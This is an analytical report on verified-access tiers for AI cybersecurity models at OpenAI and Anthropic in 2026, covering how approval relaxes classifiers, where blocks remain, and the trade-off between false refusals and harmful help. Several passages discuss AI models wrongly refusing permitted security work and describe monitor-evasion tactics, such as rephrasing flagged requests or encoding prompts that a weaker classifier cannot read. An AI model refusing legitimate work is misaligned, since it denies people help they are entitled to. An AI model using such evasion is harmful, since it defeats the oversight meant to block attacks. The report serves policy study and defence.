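After an organization is approved, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for chosen people or projects. In OpenAI's programming app, the user must also turn on a switch before sending a request. An approved security analyst can therefore leave the switch off and ask about other things in the same app under the standard safeguards.

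When OpenAI reviews an application, it considers identity and other evidence of trust, the risk, the intended use, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor measures how much good the access could do, not the applicant's intent. A student who protects only her own server would presumably score low on it, however honest she is. The factor also fits awkwardly with OpenAI's stated wish not to decide centrally who may defend themselves, because someone has to judge which applicants would strengthen the ecosystem.

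### Project Glasswing and Anthropic's single level

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use the model Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. More than 40 other organizations got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to the project. Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally, because it considered such models better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

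In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wrote that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

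Anthropic thus selected partners mainly by how much the world depends on their software. This is probably also decent evidence of intent, because few criminals maintain an operating system or a water network, and those who do would have a lot to lose. But the method does not scale to the hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic expected would need such tools. Glasswing had about 200 partners. Anthropic could not open the model to everyone else because, in its view, no developer had yet built safeguards strong and precise enough for that.

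The original Cyber Verification Program covered less powerful models. In April, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with automatic blocks on risky security requests, and professionals could apply to have some of them lifted (Help Net Security, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*). The program had only one level of approval. Anthropic divided the blocked activities into "prohibited use", such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as exploiting vulnerabilities. The ordinary application could unlock only the second category.

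Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to one customer on September 2, said that Anthropic would no longer block dual-use work by default on the customer's account. Its examples were basic penetration testing (simulated attacks with the owner's permission), red teaming and bug bounty work. A malware analyst and a professional attacker therefore got the same permission, although the analyst did not need most of it.

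On October 6 Anthropic merged Glasswing and the verification program into one program with three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access and did not need new approval for the models they already used. Members of the old verification program kept their settings on older models while Anthropic assessed them for a tier on the new ones. A member whom Anthropic placed in Defense Access would therefore have had penetration testing unblocked on Claude Opus 5 but not on its successor, Opus 5.5.

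Anthropic presented the merger alongside figures on Glasswing's results. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic found 5,500 more in open-source software. Anthropic or its partners have so far rated more than 33,000 of these as critical or high severity.

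ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that the partners' figures come from 33 reports in surveys of some of the partners, and that organizations sorted their findings in different ways. Anthropic believes the true total is at least five times higher. The number supports the claim that vetted defenders found the model useful, but it cannot show how many of the flaws they would have found with a publicly available model.

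### The tiers in December 2026

The table compares the tiers as OpenAI described them at the end of November and as Anthropic described them at the start of December. "Triage" means sorting reported flaws by urgency, and "detection engineering" means writing rules that recognize attacks.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it covers | Who can use it | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals aged 18 or over, organizations, governments | Vulnerability triage, code review, malware analysis, detection engineering, incident response, checking patches | The individual, or the staff and projects an administrator selects | None stated |
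| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Businesses and other enterprises (some individuals may have it by exception) | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development, controlled vulnerability research | The staff and projects an administrator selects | None stated |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, detection engineering, triage and validation of vulnerabilities | No default limit for organizations; an individual's approval covers only that person | Two days |
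| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organizations | Penetration testing, red teaming, imitation of known attackers, development of exploits and offensive tools | Up to 75 people | Two weeks, but currently longer because of high demand |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organizations that may test critical systems | Penetration testing and red teaming of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 people | None set |

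Daybreak Blue covers nearly the same work as Defense Access, and Daybreak Red covers nearly the same work as Red Team Access. Specialized Access has no clear counterpart at OpenAI, although the separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber also creates a small group above the ordinary Red tier. The companies differ more in what changes between tiers. Anthropic offers the same recent models, including the Mythos models, at every tier and changes the safeguards. OpenAI changes the safeguards and also reserves some models for Red.

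An organization that applies to Anthropic for a higher tier gets a lower tier while it waits, if it qualifies for that tier. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. In October, Anthropic chose each applicant's tier and aimed to answer all applications within seven business days. By December, applicants chose which tier to apply for, and each tier had its own timetable.

When an organization is granted a tier, the access also covers people whose identity Anthropic hasn't checked. Anthropic verifies the organization and the person who applies, and an administrator then adds the other users. For the two higher tiers, these users must belong to the team named in the application. Anthropic advises larger customers not to give access to employees who don't need it, but on the Team plan, which is for smaller groups, Defense Access applies to every user in the organization, whether or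 not they need it.

Anthropic does not explain the limits of 75 and 25, but one reason to have a limit is that misuse becomes likely once enough people have access, even at a company that hires carefully. Suppose each approved user has a probability *q* of misusing the access in a given year, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of *n* users does so is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is 0.1%, this is about 2.5% for 25 users, 7% for 75 and 63% for 1,000. Every administrator counts toward the limit, and an organization that exceeds it loses access in all its workspaces until it is back below the limit.

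### The US government's part

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access "in depth in collaboration with the US government". Applicants must show that they are authorized to test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems or the networks that carry payments between banks. They must also list the activities they cannot carry out with Red Team Access. According to Anthropic, most operators of critical infrastructure don't need this tier because defending a power grid is ordinary defensive work, unlike attacking one for practice.

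Anthropic does not name the participating agencies on its help page or say whether they can veto an applicant. A government could contribute information that a company lacks, for example from criminal investigations or intelligence, but it also has its own interests. A European grid operator that wants this tier must satisfy a foreign government as well as a foreign company, and that government may consider its relations with the operator's country.

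The US government can also override a developer's decision to grant access. Anthropic has reported an export control directive to suspend all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The verification program now includes later Mythos models.

Other grounds for refusal also have little to do with the applicant's honesty. Anthropic considers whether the law where an organization operates could force it to hand over its access. It also considers the risk of diversion, in which an approved user passes access or its results to people who were not approved. It is more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because those customers may reuse defensive work for attacks. An applicant can be who it claims to be and sincerely intend to defend its clients, and still be refused because of what others might do with its access.

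### What no tier unlocks

Even Specialized Access leaves some things off limits. Anthropic prohibits the following at every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system so that nobody can use it
- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with a stated malicious intent

Under Red Team Access, real-time blocks still apply to deploying ransomware and to testing high-risk safety systems, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*.

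OpenAI mostly describes its limits in terms of authorization. Daybreak users may not compromise a system or do dual-use work with malicious intent, without authorization, or beyond their authorization. In May, OpenAI also listed activities that its safeguards still blocked for users with trusted access: theft of login details, stealth, persistence (keeping access to a system after breaking in), deployment of malware, and exploitation of other people's systems.

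Anthropic gives three reasons for prohibiting a use for everyone: it has relatively little direct benefit for defense, it is overtly criminal, or it contributes to a very high degree of harm. A rough calculation helps explain the reasoning. Let *m* be the share of approved users making a given request who are malicious, *b* the benefit of answering an honest user, and *h* the harm of answering a malicious one. Answering does more good than harm on average if (1 − *m*)*b* is greater than *mh*. If one approved user in 1,000 is malicious, the developer should answer as long as *h* is less than 999 times *b*.

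A request to confirm that a flaw is real can easily pass this test because defenders gain a lot from the answer, but a request for working ransomware may fail it. The benefit *b* is close to zero when defenders have little use for the answer, and *h* can include the closure of a hospital. The share *m* is also likely to be higher for ransomware requests, because the approved users who make them are not a random sample of all approved users. Verification lowers *m* but never to zero, and a large enough *h* outweighs a very small *m*.

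The exclusions lead to false refusals when safeguards block authorized security tests. Professional red teams imitate ransomware gangs, steal passwords and try to stay hidden, because real intruders do these things and the client wants to know whether its staff would notice. Both companies also warn that their safeguards may still block approved users from doing permitted work.

OpenAI keeps safeguards in place for approved users because it does not trust its vetting completely. Its *Request Daybreak Access* states that the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work in combination with other safeguards. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, it also warned that a model with fewer safeguards could do harm through misalignment, CyberScoop reported, by acting in ways that neither its developer nor its user intended. Checks on users cannot reduce this risk because it comes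 from the model's own behavior.

### What a contract adds

A company that buys a model for its employees usually signs a contract with the developer, in which a named legal person promises to follow the rules. The contract gives the developer a different reason to trust the company than a credential does, because it binds the company after it gets access instead of showing what the company was like before. If the company breaks the promise, the developer can end the service, sue for damages or, where the terms allow, audit the company's records.

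A contract can raise the user's loss *L* in the earlier condition for deterrence, *pL* > *g*, and a right to audit can raise *p*, the probability of that loss. Both work best against a company with assets and a reputation. They do little against the criminal with a one-year-old company and two employees, who can let the company go bankrupt. A contract also puts most of the loss on the employer rather than the employee who types the request, so it deters the employee only as far as the employer supervises its staff.

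Anthropic offers Red Team and Specialized Access only to organizations that use its Enterprise plan or its API. Applicants for these tiers must attest, among other things, that they control their employees' devices and run background checks. An attestation is weaker than an audit because it requires no inspection before access begins. But it makes the organization answerable for a false statement and gives managers a reason to check whether the statement is true.

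However, a contract does not replace the review. In June, OpenAI stated that a commercial agreement or purchase alone did not guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, then its most permissive model. By November, the company was applying the same rule to all of Daybreak. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* advises most enterprise teams to start with Blue and requires separate approval for Red.

Developers have an incentive to be lenient with large accounts, because they earn money from the customers they admit and bear only part of the harm if a customer attacks a third party. This is a good reason to keep sales and approval separate. OpenAI's application process has moved in that direction. In April, enterprise teams applied through an account representative, but by November a company's own administrator could apply inside the product. The incentive remains, however, because OpenAI still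 decides both whom to sell to and whom to approve.

### Serving a firm's customers

Security companies do much of their work for clients, so an approval that excluded client work would be of little use to many professional testers. But if a firm's approval also covered its clients, a single check could give model access to thousands of organizations that nobody had examined.

Anthropic's approval covers only internal use by default, which means security work on the organization's own code, products and infrastructure. It also covers bug bounty research that people do independently and not for a client. Anything else needs a second approval for each service or product. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds:

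| Kind of offering | What the customer can do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receive finished work, such as a report, that the firm's staff produced with Claude and reviewed | Open |
| Constrained product | Use a tool built on Claude, but not direct the model or see its raw output | Open for Defense Access, if Anthropic can retain the data |
| Unconstrained product | Anything else, such as giving the model instructions | Not yet available |

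Anthropic aims to decide on an application within about a week. A firm that serves customers without this approval violates the program's terms and can lose its access. The rules have loosened since October, when Anthropic accepted applications only for managed services.

The categories rest on Anthropic's argument in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model toward harmful work. By the same argument, the risk is much lower if customers can receive only a particular output, such as a patch or a security alert. Anthropic applied this to its own product, Claude Security, in August. Customers on its Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest fixes without direct access to the model.

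With this approach, the developer needs to know less about the user. Someone who can only receive patches has no way to ask for an exploit, whatever their intentions. The approach can therefore serve people who have no credentials, which helps with false refusals that credential checks don't address.

The argument is weaker for tools that report vulnerabilities. A scanner would give an intruder who has copied a company's codebase the list of flaws he wants. Claude Security also gives each finding a category and a severity rating, which he could use to decide where to start. A skilled attacker can even work out what was wrong with the code from a patch. Anthropic intends the tool for code that the customer owns, so safety still depends on knowing whether the customer owns it. However, the intruder would have to write the exploit without Mythos 5, which may be the hardest part for an unskilled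 attacker.

Under OpenAI's simpler rule, approved customers may not resell Daybreak access, relay requests for others, build it into a product, or let outsiders use it in any other way. In June, this meant a company had to reserve a whole OpenAI organization or workspace for internal security work. A company can now instead enable Daybreak for particular projects and keep customer traffic out of them.

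OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have different rules for testing clients' systems. OpenAI lets users work on systems they don't own if they have explicit authorization to test them, so an approved firm's staff can apparently test a client's server as long as the client doesn't use the model. Anthropic requires a separate approval for this work because the system belongs to a customer. This gives Anthropic more opportunity to examine how a firm works with clients, though it still doesn't check that each client has agreed to the testing.

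OpenAI refers firms to a partner program if they want to build Daybreak into what they sell. This is probably the same partnership program, with 16 major security providers, that CyberScoop reported at the time of GPT-5.6-Cyber. Picking partners one by one resembles Glasswing more than it resembles the automated checks that OpenAI favored in April.

People who use Claude through another company's software can also apply in their own name. If a programming tool runs on Claude and its maker takes part in the program, the tool's users can ask for an enrollment link and have Anthropic verify them directly for Defense or Red Team Access. Anthropic then doesn't have to rely on the maker to judge its customers, but each customer has to complete the whole application.

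### Approval in biology

Approval for security work does not extend to other subjects. Anthropic states that the Cyber Verification Program changes only its cyber safeguards, and that its biology safeguards apply in every tier. Claude could therefore refuse to discuss a virus with a company that has Specialized Access to test a power grid. This makes sense if credentials are evidence about a particular kind of work, since accreditation in security testing does not show whether someone can handle pathogens safely.

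Anthropic also has a verification program for the life sciences, which its *Usage Policy* mentions beside the cyber program as one way users can apply for adjusted safeguards in dual-use fields. A block does not by itself mean that a user has broken the rules, according to the policy, so a biologist can apply after a refusal without admitting wrongdoing.

In *BioTIER*, Marshall and colleagues call for institutional oversight of verified scientists, which plays a smaller part in the security tiers. In security, the owner of a system can permit a test, and the employer mainly attests to its own controls. In biology, the institution would have to do more of the judging. A university's safety committee could know what a laboratory is currently working on, which a degree or passport doesn't show, but the committee would depend on what the scientists choose to report.

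## How an account's permission changes the model's replies

An approval has no effect until the developer's service looks it up and acts on it. The lookup cannot rely on what the user types, because anyone can claim to have approval. Wybitul therefore puts the lookup outside the model, in the developer's own database. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules are consistent with this arrangement.

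### From request to reply

Suppose a penetration tester at a bank asks a model to write an exploit for a published flaw. She has logged in, or her software has sent a key tied to her account, so the developer knows which account the request comes from but can't be certain who is using it.

The service looks up the account's tier, and a classifier assigns the content to a category, such as exploit development. Wybitul's scheme classifies the model's output, while the filters Anthropic described in *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* detect and block requests. Checking the request avoids generating a reply that won't be sent, but the classifier has to predict what that reply would contain. A classifier that checks the output can assess the reply directly, though the service may have to stop the model in the middle of an answer.

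Ordinary software can then compare the category with the tier. If the tester has Red Team Access, which covers exploit development, the software sends the reply.

The result also depends on which model the analyst uses. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model, is much worse at attacks than larger Claude models. Its default safeguards allow more defensive work than Claude Sonnet 5.5's but still block penetration testing, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). An unapproved analyst might therefore get an answer from Haiku to a defensive request that Sonnet blocks.

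If an account's tier does not cover a category of request, the service can give a partial answer instead of refusing, such as explaining how to fix a security flaw without providing the exploit. It can also pass the request to a weaker model. SecurityWeek reported that when a request triggers the security classifiers on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's apps automatically hand it to the older Opus 4.8. An honest user then gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none, and a malicious user gets less capable help. But Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may still refuse.

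The service can also answer while keeping a closer record. For such cases, Wybitul suggests an extra safety review before the user sees the reply, and Anthropic's program requires by default that people can review automatic flags on an approved customer's requests.

Approval changes what happens after the classifier categorizes a request, but the classifier can still get the category wrong. If it mistakes a question about reading logs for exploit development, a user with Defense Access gets a false refusal, while a user with Red Team Access gets an answer because her tier covers both categories. A high tier therefore spares its holder many mistaken blocks as well as the correct ones.

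These mistakes matter more in long tasks, because a model working as an agent may go through the check at every step. If each step independently has a probability *f* of a false block, the chance of at least one false block in *k* steps is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. Wybitul cites a false refusal rate of around 0.5% of queries for Constitutional Classifiers, a published filtering method. At that rate, a 50-step task has a 22% chance of at least one false block. The rate is probably higher for security work, where queries resemble attacks more often than ordinary queries do.

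### OpenAI's side-by-side replies

In May, OpenAI illustrated its access levels with two requests that show several of these outcomes. The first was for an exploit for a published flaw, and OpenAI printed two possible replies from ordinary GPT-5.5. One was an automatic notice that the system had flagged the chat for possible cybersecurity risk. The other was a partial answer from the model itself, offering harmless alternatives to the exploit.

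The notice comes from a classifier, while the partial answer comes from the model's training. OpenAI describes trusted access mainly as reducing classifier refusals, which would not by itself stop the model from declining. Yet GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the exploit. Perhaps the model declines such requests only some of the time, or perhaps approval also changes the instructions it receives; OpenAI does not say which.

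The notice advised users who thought the flag was wrong to rephrase the request, and pointed them to the access program. Rephrasing can help an honest user whose wording resembled an attack, but it can also help an attacker, so the advice is safe only if the classifier recognizes a harmful request in most of its wordings. Unlike rephrasing, joining the program gives the system new information about the sender.

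GPT-5.5 with trusted access also gave a partial answer to the second request, the attack on a live server. It offered to check whether systems the user owned were exposed and to plan a test that did not involve breaking in. OpenAI wrote that responsibly expanding access requires stronger confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorized. Account approval mainly helps establish who is using the model.

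### Four places to relax a refusal

A developer can let an approved account get more answers by changing the classifier, the instructions to the model, the model itself or, in Wybitul's proposal, the parts of the model that hold restricted knowledge.

| What the developer changes | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier | An extra model has to read the traffic, but the developer can adjust it quickly | It misses disguised requests and blocks honest ones, and the main model may still refuse |
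| Instructions to the model | A little more text for the model to read with each request | The model may misapply them, and they may have no effect on a separate classifier |
| A separate permissive model | The developer has to train, test, run and eventually replace another model | Anyone who gets into an approved account gets the more permissive behavior |
| Separate knowledge modules | A new way of training, but probably little delay for users | Restricted knowledge may remain in the rest of the model |

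Classifiers are the most practical place to start because they work independently of the model and a developer can change them without retraining it. A classifier that must be fast enough to keep up with the conversation is sometimes less capable than the model it monitors, and Wybitul notes that attackers can exploit the difference. An attacker might, for instance, write in a code that only the main model understands.

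A developer can compensate by blocking more of the doubtful cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards). Anthropic kept this margin while it worked to reduce the classifiers' false positives. A wider margin presumably means more false refusals for unapproved users, which makes approval more useful to honest professionals.

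Relaxing a classifier works well only if the model behind it will help. In Anthropic's tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model tested, and it refused malicious requests least often. Much of the restriction therefore comes from the classifiers, so an account for which Anthropic relaxes them gets a fairly permissive model.

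**Instructions** take almost no work to add. The developer could include a line in the system prompt stating that it has verified the user for defensive work. Unlike a user's own claim, this line would be reliable, as long as users could not write to that part of the prompt. But the model still has to interpret it. When Weidener and colleagues described the user as a credentialed researcher in the system prompt, the two Claude models they tested refused no less often. Instructions can make a model more cautious. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions used on Anthropic's own website than through the API without a system prompt. This is weaker evidence that instructions can safely make a model more permissive.

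**A separate model** such as GPT-5.5-Cyber avoids that problem, because its training has made it more willing to help. OpenAI did not expect it to outperform GPT-5.5 on every security test, so approved users might have to choose between the more willing model and the more capable one. The developer also has to repeat the work for later generations. OpenAI, for example, plans to retire GPT-5.5-Cyber.

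Wybitul describes a different kind of separate model, in which each version lacks the knowledge its users are not allowed to have. This would be very secure, because no prompt can extract knowledge that a model does not contain. He considers it impractical because a developer might need dozens of versions. GPT-5.5-Cyber does not provide this protection. If it differs from GPT-5.5 mainly in willingness, then the ordinary model has most of the same knowledge, and an attacker who jailbreaks it can get that knowledge without approval.

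**Knowledge modules** are Wybitul's attempt to get the security of separate models at a lower cost. A developer would first remove the restricted knowledge from a model, then train a new model to imitate the stripped one, adding a small module for each restricted category. Training would put what the new model learns about virology, for example, only into the virology module. When a user asked about a virus, the model would activate that module to answer. A monitor outside the model would detect the activation, check the user's authorization, and stop the reply if the user had none. An attacker who kept the module switched off to avoid the monitor would also lose access to the knowledge inside it.

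Wybitul calls this method "entirely theoretical", and his review of existing techniques suggests how it could fail. He notes that many methods for removing knowledge only hide it, and that capabilities are hard to remove without side effects. If the first step left some virology knowledge in the main part of the model, an attacker could reach it without activating the module, and the monitor would not detect this.

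### Permission by workspace and role

In most organizations, approval applies to part of an account rather than to a person. On Anthropic's API, an administrator assigns a tier to a workspace, a separate area with its own members and settings. On the Enterprise plan, the administrator assigns it to a company-defined role. Anthropic advises companies to keep each tier in its own workspace or role. Red teamers would get Red Team Access, other security staff and some developers would get Defense Access, and everyone else would get neither.

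The tester at the bank might therefore belong to two workspaces. She gets the exploit if she sends her request from the red team's workspace, but the safeguards should block it if she uses the company's default workspace, because an administrator cannot assign a tier to that one. Her intention is the same in both cases, but her choice of the red team's workspace is modest evidence that the request is part of the work her employer set that workspace up for. It also leaves a record where her manager would expect to find such requests.

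A company can also limit accidental access by keeping the workspace for its own security work separate from the one that handles its customers' requests. A customer who asks its chatbot for an exploit then does not benefit from the approval granted to its red team. A company cannot make this separation on the Team plan, where access applies to the whole organization.

Narrow permissions can cause false refusals for administrative reasons. An approval applies to one organization, and Anthropic counts a company's Claude account and its API account as two. If a tester's employer applied through one of them, the approval does not cover her work in the other. It also does not cover her if she uses her personal account or if her administrator has not yet assigned the tier. In all these cases Anthropic has already checked her employer, but the system does not connect that check with her request.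 Anthropic advises approved users who are still blocked to check for these problems first.

### Instructions from business customers

Many people use a model inside another company's product, such as a programming tool or a bank's help desk. That company writes the system prompt. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to give this prompt more weight than a user's message, but not enough to override the model developer's own rules. This makes sense because the company has accepted the developer's terms and can lose access to the model if it breaks them, while the developer may know nothing about the company's users.

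But a company learns nothing about its users by accepting terms. A statement in the system prompt that all users are security professionals is good evidence if the company admits only staff of accredited firms. If it admits anyone with an email address, the statement is no better evidence than a user's own claim, even if the company believes it.

Anthropic's verification program requires separate approval for customer use, so a business cannot extend its own approval to its customers through a system prompt. For example, a software company with Red Team Access could not put a chatbot on its website and use the system prompt to give visitors permission to receive exploits.

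Stating a malicious intent rules out a request in every tier of the program, but stating a good intent does not raise a user's tier. Honest users have no reason to say they mean harm, so such a statement is strong evidence against the sender. Both honest and dishonest users have reason to claim good intentions, so that claim does little to distinguish them.

The attestations Anthropic accepts from applicants are also just statements, but Anthropic can hold a registered organization to them. A stranger who makes the same claim in a prompt risks little more than a refusal.

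### Leaving the check to the language model

A developer could also tell the model which tier the user has, give it the rules, and let it decide. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models do this with databases, where the right decision is always clear.

The experiment used two public collections of questions about databases, Spider and BIRD, with four roles for each database. The first role could see everything, the second only some tables, the third only some columns of each table, and the fourth very little. The model had to translate a question into a database query if the role could see every table and column the query used, and otherwise reply "Access Denied". An ordinary program applied this rule to label about 55,000 combinations of question and role.

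Klisura and colleagues compared three designs. In the first, one model read the role, the rules and the question, and made the decision itself. In the second, a model wrote the query without considering permission, and a language-model verifier checked it against the rules. In the third, they trained small models on examples of correct decisions.

The table shows two kinds of error, calculated from the published scores, for the first two designs when the models received no worked examples. Each arrow goes from the first design's result to the second's.

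| Model and collection | Forbidden questions allowed | Refusals that hit permitted questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Spider | 29.2% → 13.8% | 8.8% → 10.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B), Spider | 8.1% → 13.2% | 24.1% → 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), Spider | 42.3% → 12.4% | 6.5% → 13.4% |
| Mistral 7B, Spider | 43.9% → 15.8% | 35.8% → 9.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, BIRD | 23.8% → 5.3% | 35.1% → 22.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B), BIRD | 6.4% → 5.2% | 36.4% → 22.7% |
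| Llama 3.1 (8B), BIRD | 17.0% → 7.3% | 48.9% → 23.4% |
| Mistral 7B, BIRD | 38.7% → 13.1% | 49.8% → 23.1% |

The separate check usually reduced both the share of refusals that were mistaken and the number of forbidden questions allowed, but less consistently than Klisura and colleagues suggest. On Spider, GPT-4o-mini and Llama allowed fewer forbidden questions but made a larger share of their refusals in error, and DeepSeek allowed more forbidden questions than it did without the check. When GPT-4o-mini received worked examples, its combined score was worse with the separate check on both collections.

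The trained Mistral model had the best result of any design on Spider, allowing only 7.1% of the forbidden questions, but Klisura and colleagues had trained it on that dataset. On BIRD, it allowed 19.3% of the forbidden questions, and 43.8% of its refusals were of permitted ones. Longer rules also made every design less reliable. When the rules were long instead of short, the combined score on BIRD (1 is perfect) fell from 0.90 to 0.69 for GPT-4o-mini with a separate check, and from 0.77 to 0.55 for the trained Mistral model. A developer that described every tier, exception and model in the prompt might see a similar decline.

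These models are small and several generations old, so current ones would probably make fewer errors. But the test was easier than real access decisions in other ways. The rules were precise, and the model always received the user's true role, so none of the errors came from users lying. OpenAI and Anthropic have to apply vaguer categories, and some of their users will try to deceive the model.

Once a query exists, a simple program like the one that labeled the questions can find which tables and columns it uses and check whether the user may see them, the same way every time. Deciding whether a request amounts to exploit development takes judgment, so a developer needs a model for that step. But the developer has no reason to let a model also decide whether Defense Access covers exploit development, or whether this account has Defense Access. Klisura and colleagues also recommend combining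 language models with structured enforcement. With this division, the classifier could still choose the wrong category, but a persuasive prompt could not change the account's tier.

### Anthropic's test of its tiers

In October 2026, Anthropic tested how much its access tiers change what Claude Opus 5.5 can do. It used CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage cyber operations under realistic constraints. Help Net Security reported that the model had five attempts at each of ten challenges under each tier's safeguards. ETV Bharat reported the success rate without any safeguards.

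| Level of access | Runs blocked | Runs completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 of 50 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| No safeguards | (none to block them) | 67.6% |

The differences between the levels are far too large to be due to chance. The same model went from no successes to 34 when Anthropic changed the safeguards, so approval accounts for nearly all of the difference in results on these tasks. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic said the results gave it confidence that it could safely share advanced cyber skills with more defenders.

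The absence of any block is better evidence that Red Team Access did not hinder the model on these challenges than the similarity between the 68% and 67.6% success rates. With 50 runs, the true success rate under Red Team Access could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 79%, and the range is probably wider because the runs cover only ten different challenges. The 67.6% rate without safeguards must also come from a different number of runs, since no whole number out of 50 gives that figure.

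ETV Bharat treats the result without safeguards as the result for Specialized Access, but that tier has the fewest blocks and may still have some. The test also doesn't show how Specialized Access differs from Red Team Access in practice. Apparently none of the ten challenges required an action that Red Team Access still blocks, such as deploying ransomware.

The four successes under Defense Access matter because individuals can get this tier, and it is not meant for offensive operations. Every run that the safeguards failed to block succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. But the attempts may not be independent. If all four successes came from one challenge that looked like defensive work, repeated attempts at the other nine might achieve nothing. Repeated blocks could also alert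 Anthropic, which can withdraw access.

Anthropic ran the test on its own safeguards, and the results would be more convincing if an outside group repeated the test with attackers who disguise each step as defensive work. The test also covered only offensive tasks, so it doesn't show whether the safeguards block legitimate defensive work. A filter useless to defenders, such as one that blocked every message containing the word "security", might also stop all 50 unapproved runs at the first prompt.

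To measure false refusals, a study would have to run a set of legitimate defensive tasks at every level of access and count how many the safeguards blocked. Anthropic publishes false refusal rates for some of its models. Haiku 5.5 wrongly refused 0.82% of harmless requests, but Help Net Security notes that the evaluations left out some of the protections Anthropic uses in production. The rate for an approved malware analyst would have to include tasks the classifiers block. Anthropic warns that the classifiers may still block permitted work, which suggests that this rate is above zero.

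## Whether verification removes the refusal trade-off

Anthropic's test showed that approval can change a model's replies almost completely. It didn't show whether approval removes the trade-off between refusing honest users and helping malicious ones, because a developer could make far fewer mistakes of both kinds and still have to accept more of one to reduce the other.

### The argument in five premises

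The case for verification rests on these premises:

1. Legitimate and malicious users send identical requests.
2. Some attribute that a developer can verify is more common among legitimate users than among malicious ones.
3. The attribute is costly to fake.
4. Users without the attribute keep the answers they had.
5. Checking the attribute costs less than it gains.

If the verified attribute is more common among legitimate users than malicious ones, a developer that verifies users can make fewer errors, or less harmful ones, than a developer that looks only at the text. This difference is not enough to remove the refusal trade-off. Removing it would require every legitimate user to have the attribute and every malicious user to lack it.

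The argument also needs the premise that unverified users keep the answers they could get before, because otherwise verification could leave some honest users worse off. A developer could reduce total errors while taking answers away from honest people who cannot verify themselves.

A similar case arose in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. If Anthropic had already checked its American users' passports, it could have kept serving them. But no document proves intent the way a passport proves nationality, so a developer that verifies security testers has to accept some errors.

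### A worked case

Suppose a developer receives 10,000 identical requests, each from a different person, and 100 of the senders are malicious. Of the 9,900 legitimate senders, 60% have passed verification, compared with 5% of the malicious ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore 12. (The numbers are invented, since no developer has published real ones.)

If the developer answers only verified senders, it answers 5,940 legitimate people and 5 malicious ones, and wrongly refuses the other 3,960 legitimate senders. A rule based on the text alone has to treat all 10,000 requests alike, so it can only refuse a random share of them. To let through only 5 malicious senders, it must refuse 95% of requests, including those from 9,405 legitimate senders.

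| Rule | False refusals | Harmful compliances |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 9,900 | 0 |
| Refuse 95% at random | 9,405 | 5 |
| Refuse 40% at random | 3,960 | 60 |
| Answer only verified senders | 3,960 | 5 |
| Answer everyone | 0 | 100 |

Verification here produces 5,445 fewer false refusals than a random rule with the same 5 harmful compliances, and 55 fewer harmful compliances than a random rule with the same 3,960 false refusals. But the trade-off remains. The developer would have to help the 95 unverified malicious senders to eliminate the remaining 3,960 false refusals, and refuse 5,940 more legitimate people to eliminate the remaining 5 harmful compliances.

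Which rule is best depends on how bad one harmful compliance is. Let *h* now be the harm of one harmful compliance divided by the benefit of one legitimate answer. Without verification, answering everyone brings 9,900 units of benefit and 100*h* units of harm, so it is worthwhile if *h* is below 99. With verification, the developer can decide separately for each group:

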